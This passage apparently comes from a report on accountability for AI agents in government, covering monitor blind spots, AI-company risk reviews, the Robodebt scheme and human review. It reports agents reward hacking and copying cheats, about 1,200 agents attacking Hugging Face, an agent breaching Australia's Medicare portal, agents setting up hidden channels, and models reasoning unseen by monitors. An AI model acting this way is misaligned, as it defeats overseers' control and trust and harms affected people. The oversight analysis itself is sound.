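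Collusion also becomes easier. Robinson and Friday would have to talk to each other to collude, but two copies of the same model can arrive at the same wrong answer without communicating.

### Why three monitors can be little better than one

An agency that does not trust one monitor to catch every fault may buy several. If each of three monitors misses 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of faults will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

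Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to all three monitors. Each monitor still misses 10% of faults, made up of the invisible 5% and another 5% that it misses by chance. Together the three now miss about 5%, because extra monitors help only with faults that at least one of them can detect. This is called correlated error, and the table shows that adding monitors does little to reduce it.

| Number of monitors | Faults missed out of 100,000 if misses are independent | Faults missed if 5% are invisible to all |
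|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5,263 |
| 3 | 100 | 5,014 |
| 5 | 1 | 5,000 |

The agency cannot tell whether two monitors share a blind spot by testing each one separately, because each scores 90% either way. It has to give both monitors the same planted faults and count how many they both miss. Out of 1,000 faults, two independent monitors would both miss about 10, while two with the shared blind spot would both miss about 53. The test works only if some of the planted faults fall in that blind spot.

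Adding a monitor that misses different faults can help more than adding another good one of the same kind. Suppose a clerk misses 40% of all faults, independently of the machines. Added to the three monitors, she would cut the undetected faults from 5,014 to about 2,000, while a fourth machine like the first three would leave about 5,000. The clerk could read only a small part of the files, so in practice she would be most useful checking a random sample.

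Agents may miss the same error if their models learned from similar data or if they use the same records. The tenant's assessor and fraud scorer may both have relied on the same rent record. If that record was wrong, the agency could have stopped her payment even if it had bought its three agents from three different companies.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and in a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when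 different companies had built them. An agency that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less independence than it expects.

Models may also judge similar models too leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. When models judged other models' answers, they tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Models' mistakes also overlapped more as the models became more capable.

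Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and answering exam questions is not the same as auditing a benefits decision, so the exact figures may not carry over. The trend is more worrying than the figures, because an agency would normally replace an old monitor with a more capable one. Near the end of the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. Claude may well find real weaknesses in the argument, but these results suggest that its approval would add little to the company's.

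### How well AI monitors work at present

Anthropic's August report showed outsiders in unusual detail how a leading company monitors its own agents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend.

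Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A tax office or benefits agency would have less expertise than Anthropic, and its AI agents could wrongly cut off someone's income without exceptional abilities.

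Monitoring also has to cover every agent, which can be hard even for an AI company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a heading about agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. When Anthropic searched for security incidents, it first used AI agents to find the relevant records quickly. They missed a set of transcripts, which came to light in August while the company was gathering records requested by METR, an outside body. Those transcripts showed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

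Most monitors of AI agents read what a model writes, including the reasoning it writes down as it works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic expects this kind of monitoring to catch less in future, because more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens any system that depends on reasoning logs, such as the Emirati control tower, and will weaken it further as governments adopt more capable models.

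The alternative, known as interpretability, is to inspect the model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's team had long hoped to explain completely how such models work, but in December 2026 it announced that it was concentrating on research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of Anthropic's monitors are already based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They also require access to the model's internals, which a government that rents a model from a company usually lacks. The government would have to rely on the company's monitor or insist on access in the contract.

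An investigation in the summer of 2026 came close to a real case of the regress. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together to cheat on security tests and in the process attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited three investigators from METR to find out what had happened. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They considered such agents unreliable at this kind of work but thought it "completely infeasible" to read the material by hand in the time available. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but admitted they might have missed some. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, did not have strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change.

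That admission is more useful to a parliament or court than a clean report would have been, because it shows how far they can trust the findings. A benefits agency's machine auditor could also report how many logs it had read, how many of those a person had reread, and how often the person and the machine disagreed.

### Cheating that spreads

In a large system, a monitor both watches other agents and changes what they see, for example by marking their work as accepted or rejected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the effects of this in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

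In one experiment, Vaid told agents that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others.

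The most important result for monitoring is that most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. After an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% of agents cheated, but that figure is hard to interpret on its own because about as many cheated in the first experiment, where they had no example to copy. The comparison in which only the label changed suggests that catching a cheat gives little protection if other agents can still read it. A benefits agency should therefore move rejected work out of the agents' reach but keep it, because an investigator or a court may need it later.

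Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on the project 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through examples in the code. He tested only one agent on one project, so the result hardly refutes Vaid, but it suggests that what agents are told about acceptance matters a great deal. The agent never removed the cheat either, which suggests that an agent that behaves well does not necessarily monitor others.

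Some AI agents act against cheating by other agents. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes what happened when Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set 100 agents to work on unsolved mathematical problems and gave them a shared message board. Within an hour some agents had found a way to cheat, and it spread through the group. Without human prompting, other agents began to audit the false proofs, warn their peers, lodge complaints and propose ways to close the loophole, rather like Hurwicz's intervenors. The researchers concluded that designers should give agents rules, gradually increasing penalties and open channels that people can monitor, because agents without such channels may set up hidden ones.

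Agents that report cheating would help a government control its machines, but it could not count on them. The same kind of system produced both the agents that cheated and the agents that objected, and nobody had chosen in advance which ones would object. Their complaints also need to reach somebody with the power to act on them. In the benefits agency, a warning from the fraud scorer about the assessor would be of little use if it went only to the auditor.

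### Records of the state's own

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The three-month delay matters more than the damage because, during that time, the government could not warn anyone, question the company or check whether the effects really were minor. It had not chosen to use this agent, so it had no contract giving it a right to the agent's logs. If its own records had shown the breach, it would not have had to wait for someone to tell it.

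A state therefore needs records that do not come from the agent's owner. The portal's own log can show when an outside system entered, what it requested and what it received. An investigator would still need the company's records to learn why the agent acted as it did. The investigator could then check each set of records against the other, so a company that left out an entry would risk being caught.

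The same applies to the agents a state runs itself, as the case of Asimov's canal engineer suggested. In the benefits agency, the auditor reads logs that the assessor writes. A separate copy of each incoming document and outgoing decision, kept by a body that runs none of the agents, would let someone reconstruct the tenant's case even if the agency's logs were incomplete. This archive would hold much private information about claimants, so it would need strict limits on who could search it and for what purpose.

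### Who owns, adjusts and can switch off the monitor

An auditor that raises many alarms takes up an agency's staff time and embarrasses it, so an agency that controls its own auditor has a reason to make it less sensitive. It can do this without breaking a rule or telling anyone. The auditor's supplier may be no stricter, because it can lose customers by embarrassing them. Shark recommends independent auditors, as in finance, and leaves open whether governments, industry groups or independent bodies should set their standards.

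METR's October review for Anthropic shows how independence can be limited in practice. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. It used neither right, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers had to take METR's word for this, and they might never have seen an unwelcome review.

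The terms had improved by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could still remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether the missing material mattered to its findings. The company also gave METR extensive internal data for a related study of how fast AI was speeding up its research, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster.

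A tax agency could give a similar reason for keeping its fraud model secret, since publishing it might help people to cheat. That is often a good reason to keep a model from the public, but not from an official inspector bound to confidentiality. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something stronger than the arrangement with METR. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he wants government agencies or licensed outside bodies to test the most advanced models, evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, and regulators to be able to block a model's release or internal use. But his proposal concerns the companies that build AI, and it leaves open who would inspect a ministry that uses it.

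*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) proposes an answer taken from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary and political thinker. Sun wanted five branches of government instead of three, including a "control" power that could impeach and censure officials, carry out audits and order corrections. He did not want to leave these functions to the legislature, because he thought a hostile majority would use them too often and a friendly one not at all. Taiwan partly adopted his model and has a Control Yuan with these functions.

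For AI, Bogiatzis-Gibbons imagines a body outside the executive that could, within fixed limits, stop a government system, restrict where officials use it or require changes to its development. It would enforce laws that specifically authorise each use, and the public would at least have to know that each system exists. Sun thought voters should elect the control power, but in Taiwan they do not. If a new branch would be too large a reform, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests an agency with a board that the legislature appoints and the executive can remove only for good cause. He thinks even this would be difficult in the United States because of Supreme Court decisions on how independent an agency can be from the president.

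This proposal addresses a lack of independence in the arrangements described so far. The Emirati tower belongs to the government whose agents it watches, and the duty manager who can halt the benefits agents works for the agency that wants them to keep running. A control body would not deliver a service, so it would have no deadline to meet. It could also be a forum in Bovens's sense, whereas a machine auditor can only supply a forum with evidence.

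A control body would not escape the regress, because someone would have to watch it too. Hurwicz's circle is more promising among public institutions than among copies of a model. Courts can review what the control body does, the legislature can question its board, voters can replace the legislature, and the body can inspect the systems that courts and ministries use. These institutions have different staff, interests and sources of information, so they are less likely to overlook the same fault. They could lose that advantage if they all bought the same AI model to read their files. A control body would do better to rely partly on methods that the ministries' monitors do not use, such as planting its own test cases and having people read a random sample of files.

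The power to switch a system off may also be weaker than it sounds. In Kentucky, according to Bogiatzis-Gibbons, officials withdrew an automated fraud detection system that made many errors, but social work remained automated and its staff had lost skills. If the benefits agency had also lost most of the people who could read its files, a control body might restrict systems more often than it stopped them. For example, it could let the assessor keep approving claims but forbid the agents to end a payment until a person had compared the rent record with the tenant's receipts.

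## How responsibility is spread among people and machines

An independent body with complete records could work out exactly how the tenant lost her housing benefit and still find nobody who deserved the blame. People have several names for this kind of outcome and often use them interchangeably, although they describe different failures with different remedies.

### Many hands, gaps, crumple zones and sinks

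Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government decision, and in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. This can happen without any machine, as when one official drafts a rule, another approves the budget and a third signs the letters, and each step looks reasonable to the person who takes it.

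A responsibility gap can arise even if only one person is involved. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. He argued that we normally hold a machine's operator responsible because the operator can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its operator nor its maker may be able to predict its behaviour. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept some harms for which it could not justly hold anybody responsible.

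When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the wrong person. The nearest human operator may absorb it, which protects the system, despite having had little control over that system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice in handling such a situation.

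An accountability sink is an arrangement that leaves nobody able to change a decision. Dan Davies, a British writer on economics, coined the term in his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*. For example, a traveller whose flight has been cancelled by the airline complains to the agent at the gate. The agent has to follow a policy and can neither change it nor pass the complaint to whoever wrote it. Davies holds that people are accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

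All of these could occur in the benefits agency. Its managers, lawyers and suppliers are the many hands, and the fraud scorer might create a responsibility gap if nobody could predict its behaviour. The duty manager would be a convenient crumple zone because his name is on the shift rota. If the clerk who answers the tenant's phone call can read the decision but not reverse it, the clerk's desk is an accountability sink for the tenant's complaint. Letting the clerk restore payments would remove the sink, but it would not make the fraud scorer more predictable.

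### The argument that nobody is to blame

The gap argument is short:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew it might happen and had enough control to prevent it.
2. For some harms that automated systems cause, no individual had both the knowledge and the control.
3. So nobody deserves blame for those harms.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

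The first premise overstates how much a person must know to be blamed. A driver who hits a cyclist because he was looking at his phone did not know she was there, but we blame him because he should have known. Similarly, a minister who buys a learning system can foresee that it will wrongly cut off some tenant's payments, even though she cannot foresee whose. If she has provided no quick way to restore them, she is to blame for that, however unpredictable the software is.

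This makes Matthias's gap much smaller but does not close it. Suppose the minister tested the system properly and set up a fast appeal, but could not have foreseen a particular harm. She took a reasonable risk that turned out badly, like a surgeon who operates well but whose patient dies. Blaming the minister would be unfair, but the tenant has still lost her rent money.

The second premise is harder to establish than it looks. Even if one official had the knowledge and another had the control, the one with control could often have asked. Thompson did not think that many hands excused anybody. He wanted to judge each official separately, by what that person had contributed and by whether excuses such as ignorance, or the claim that someone else would have done the same, were valid. Blame also does not shrink as more people share it, so two people who push a car off a cliff together are each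 fully to blame.

Daniel Tigard goes further in a 2021 article, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He treats responsibility as a set of practices that can adapt to new technology. We can ask whose values an action reflects, demand reasons for it or impose sanctions, and one of these may be appropriate when the others are not. He thinks we can even respond to a machine in some of these ways, for example by correcting it.

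Tigard is right that people rarely run out of ways to respond. But retraining a model does little for a tenant who wants an apology, and a response can be unfair, as blaming the duty manager would be.

A different reply accepts that blame may sometimes be missing and denies that much follows from it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in their 2021 article *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate problems that the argument runs together:

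- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved do not understand the system well enough to explain their own part in what happened.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens and their representatives cannot get an explanation from officials.
- In an active responsibility gap, people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm beforehand, or cannot carry it out.

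If the gap argument works, it establishes only the culpability gap. Officials can still owe an explanation when nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want both the technology and the organisation around it to respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person to understand the system and their own responsibility for it. That is a lot to ask of a large agency, but it gives people something to do before harm occurs.

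An office or institution can also be held responsible even if no one is at fault, as when a court orders the benefits agency to repay the tenant. But officials may then learn that they face no consequences for carelessness. Holding institutions responsible therefore works better when individuals are judged too.

### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is an unusually well documented test of these ideas. Investigators questioned the people involved under oath, read thousands of internal documents and identified individuals by name. The main account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge.

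The human services department, which paid out benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had earned more than they reported. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection of passages from the inquiry's report by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, explains the method. Software compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the pay that people had reported to the department, and picked out 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. The department asked the people concerned to explain the difference online. If someone did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, often the whole year, and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

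Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in all. Her job ends, and she claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, she may earn A$150 a fortnight before it falls, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Her employer's return says she worked the whole year, so the software divides A$26,000 by 26.

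| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$75 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| Debt with a 10% penalty | A$0 | A$6,077.50 |

She owes nothing but gets a bill for more than A$6,000. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not. An expert who reported to the royal commission pointed out in The Conversation that averaging worked particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

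The department had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement that the figure was right. Its officers had also looked at the file and could require employers to provide details. Under Robodebt, people had to prove their own earnings from up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep the evidence. The penalty was even harder to justify, because it required proof that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income.

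### Who knew, and how the warnings disappeared

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in a second department (social services) advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. Australian law sets benefits by what a person actually earned each fortnight.

In February 2015 officials sent a briefing to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister. The royal commission read the briefing as recognising that averaging would need a change in the law and was likely to produce wrong figures. Morrison told the officials to develop the idea further.

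The proposal no longer contained the warning when it reached the cabinet committee on spending in March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the royal commission had referred, reconstructed how this happened. Mark Withnell, a senior manager in human services, told officials in the social services department that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew and intended that it would. The social services department then stopped insisting on new legislation. The final proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change. It was one of 51 from the same portfolio, and ministers on the committee worked mostly from short summaries by the finance department. They approved it on 25 March.

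A second warning came later that year, when a pilot's results implied that about 60% of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably wrong because they relied on averaging. Senior managers measured success by the number of reviews and the amount saved, and in 2016 they left staff concerns out of their briefings to the minister.

In early 2017 the press reported many complaints, and an employee told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, learned of this on 10 January and in less than 15 minutes dictated a response that did not address the incorrect debts.

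The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against government, opened an inquiry that could have ended the scheme. Social services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice. They later handed it over with new advice that defended averaging, and told the Ombudsman that the 2014 lawyers had considered a different proposal. The royal commission found that the new advice was wrong and that somebody had put pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed after a pause. The Ombudsman fits Bovens's definition of a forum, but the people it was investigating had falsified the account it was judging.

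Other checks also failed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals while the scheme continued. Some people who had received debt notices died by suicide. The royal commission found that these deaths may have led the department to review those cases, but not the scheme. In 2018 the Ombudsman again asked about legality, and officials replied that averaging used the best available evidence.

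The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone only after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful. Almost five years had passed since the first advice. Morrison, the heads of both departments and their chief lawyers could each have asked for an independent opinion much earlier. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks such an opinion before the cabinet decision would very probably have stopped the scheme unless parliament changed the law.

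### Compensation and the findings on individuals

As an institution, the Australian state has answered for Robodebt at great expense. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a total of A$1.75 billion in debts. In 2022 it paid about A$112 million more to settle a class action. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement and won another A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will share it, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), an average of about A$3,800 each.

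According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who want an individual assessment of their losses are expected to start receiving payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Because the parties settled, the court did not have to decide whether any minister or official had committed misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that can involve knowingly acting unlawfully or being recklessly indifferent to whether one's conduct is lawful. But the judge, Beach (2026), called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and referred to "ministerial incompetence" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

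Individuals have faced milder consequences. The public service investigated 16 people and found that 12 had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions, but the Australian Public Service Commission's *Robodebt Code of Conduct process* explains that those who had already resigned or retired received none. The royal commission had recommended changing the law so that the public service could formally discipline former staff and agency heads.

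The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent lawyer reconsidered the decision and reversed it. In March 2026 the commission reported that Withnell had acted corruptly by misleading social services officials, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had done so by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of human services.

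Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution. The commission got its explanation because it can compel people to answer its questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them, and without the answers a jury would have had reasonable doubt.

The two inquiries disagreed most clearly about people at the top. The royal commission concluded that Campbell knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent, The Northern Daily Leader reported. The anti-corruption commission later found no corrupt conduct on her part, though the public service had found her responsible for 12 breaches of its code. The royal commission thought the evidence raised the question of whether Morrison had dishonestly failed to make an obvious inquiry. The anti-corruption commission replied that if he had asked, his department would probably have assured him, wrongly, that the scheme was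 legal. It added that a minister may be "ultimately responsible" for such a failure without any personal failing. Morrison welcomed the finding and said, in a statement quoted by AAP, that his department's advice had been wrong.

That finding is a clear example of holding an officeholder responsible without personal fault. It also shows the weakness of the idea, because Morrison had been out of government since 2022 and had no post left to lose by 2026. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the scheme took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse. She told reporters that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

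### Did the machine create the gap?

Robodebt did not produce the gap that Matthias described, because its software did not learn and did what its designers intended. Its central step was to divide annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and anyone who knew how casual workers are paid could have predicted the mistakes. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021, thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, although he saw little evidence that they knew the system was unlawful. If the first premise is amended to include what people should have known, many individuals were to blame.

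The second premise also fails, though the number of people involved did make a difference. Withnell had the knowledge and a great deal of control. Wilson knew what her department had told the Ombudsman and what it had left out. Many of the others lacked knowledge because colleagues had kept it from them. People who withhold a warning cause the resulting ignorance; it is not inherent in large organisations. Morrison's case, at least in the anti-corruption commission's view, comes closer to the real problem of many hands, since each document he relied on had come through the normal process with the normal signatures.

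Besides serving as an excuse, the machine made the scheme's scale possible. Before Robodebt, officers had reviewed about 20,000 files for each tax year, and the scheme planned to cover about 14 times as many. The promised savings of roughly a billion dollars depended on that number, which no government could have reached by asking employers one at a time. Automation also removed the officers who would have noticed that a particular debt made no sense. The whistleblower reported that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already supplied. The department had built what Davies calls an accountability sink, in which a person could complain to an employee who could see the mistake but was not permitted to correct it.

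In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, Robodebt had a public accountability gap for about four years but no culpability gap. Officials created most of the accountability gap by hiding information, and the software widened it by increasing the number of victims and reducing the number of employees who could help them. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that later reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. One of those causes was political pressure for savings, which a better algorithm would not have relieved.

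### When every part belongs to someone else

The Australian departments largely designed Robodebt themselves. A government that now buys AI agents may depend on one company for the model, another for the finished product and a third for the monitoring software. The United Nations University's article on AI and hidden information describes the likely result: the developer says the institution chose how to use the model, the institution says the vendor built the system, and the vendor blames the training data.

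Suppose a developer updates the model used by the benefits agency's assessor. The new version treats a month without a rent receipt as a month without a tenancy. The tenant's landlord lost two receipts, so the assessor ends her benefit. A monitoring agent from another company checks the log, finds that the assessor followed its instructions, and lets the decision stand.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | What it can say in its defence |
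|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The update handles missing records differently | The model | It announced the update and did not know who used the model for rent |
| Supplier of the assessor | The old version passed its tests | When the update takes effect | The contract required prompt updates |
| Benefits agency | A tenant can be entitled without every receipt | Whether the assessor can end payments | The monitor reported no fault |
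| Monitoring company | The assessor obeyed its instructions | What the monitor checks | The contract did not ask it to check receipts |

The table leaves out the two agents because neither can be held accountable, although between them they took every step in the tenant's case. Each of the four organisations has a defence like Morrison's, since it relied on an assurance from somebody whose job was to give it. In Robodebt those assurances failed because people lied, but here the tenant loses her home even if everyone tells the truth, which makes this a better candidate for a real culpability gap. Even so, the agency should probably have asked what an update might do before it let software end payments, and the supplier should have tested the update.

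Evidence would also be harder to get. The royal commission could read the emails of two government departments. An inquiry into the tenant's case would need test results from the supplier, a record of changes from the developer and the instructions given to the monitor. Those companies may be abroad, and their contracts may treat the records as confidential. One of them may have gone out of business, which would make it even harder to question than a retired official.

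In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that governments should assign responsibility earlier, when they decide what a system may optimise and when it may act alone. He says the important judgments are already in the design by the time an official reviews an output. Robodebt supports his argument, because the decisive choice was to use averaging at all. His approach covers the tenant's case less completely, because that problem began with an update long after anybody had approved the design. The approach would have to cover every later change that could affect people's payments, and somebody would have to decide which changes those were.

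A government could start by making the agency fully responsible to the tenant, whichever company caused the mistake. She would only have to claim her money back from the agency, which could then recover the cost from the companies. The Emirati minister and the Albanian court both said that institutions stay responsible for what their AI does, which lends some support to this rule. The rule would also give the agency a reason to write better contracts, with advance notice of updates, access to logs and any liability cap set high enough that the supplier cannot ignore it.

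Because the agency would be spending public money, one named official should also have to approve each significant change. She would need the test results, enough staff to understand them, and the power to keep the old version running or return cases to human caseworkers. If she approved the update without looking at the tests, she would deserve blame for neglecting a job she was able to do. If the contract let the developer change the model without her consent, she would be a moral crumple zone, meaning she would take the blame for something she had little control over.

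## Whether a human reviewer keeps government accountable

Most governments that promise human control of AI mean that a person reviews the software's recommendation in each case and approves or rejects it. This is more limited than giving a named official power over every update. The reasoning is that someone who could have rejected a recommendation becomes responsible for the decision by accepting it, and a court or parliament can then ask her to justify it. On this view, a government that has a person review every decision stays accountable, however much of the work the software does.

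Much depends on whether she really could have rejected it. Suppose the benefits agency responds to the tenant's case by having a clerk approve every stopped payment. To reject one for good reason, the clerk would need:

- information, meaning the rent record and the tenant's letters as well as the risk score
- competence, both in housing rules and in the mistakes this software tends to make
- time to read the file
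- authority to keep the payment going without asking anyone else
- freedom from any penalty for disagreeing, such as a manager who counts her rejections as delays

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers have to know they may override the system, and that their training should include cases the system got wrong.

A clerk who lacks all this can still sign, but if a parliamentary committee later asks her why the payment stopped, she can only say that the score was high, which the committee already knew. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

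### What governments ask of reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and found three approaches. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by software. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input, which roughly means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other evidence.

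Green thinks all three fail. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Some of these laws also let people ask for human intervention afterwards, but that leaves the work to someone the decision has already harmed. Discretion is already normal in courts and welfare offices, and he cites evidence that officials often use it badly. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" input precisely enough to test whether a particular review qualifies.

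His conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms rests on research up to 2021, including several experiments with people who did not do such work professionally. Later studies of professionals support part of his conclusion.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead to two kinds of error. The duty manager makes an error of omission if he does nothing because the machine auditor raised no alarm. The clerk makes an error of commission if she stops a payment because the score is high, even though the receipts in front of her show that the tenant is entitled to it.

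*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often medical experts replaced a right answer with a wrong one after receiving advice from AI. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with the advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds 67 times about whether a sample was above or below a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these wrong changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

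Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's 2023 article *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc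 call this selective adherence.

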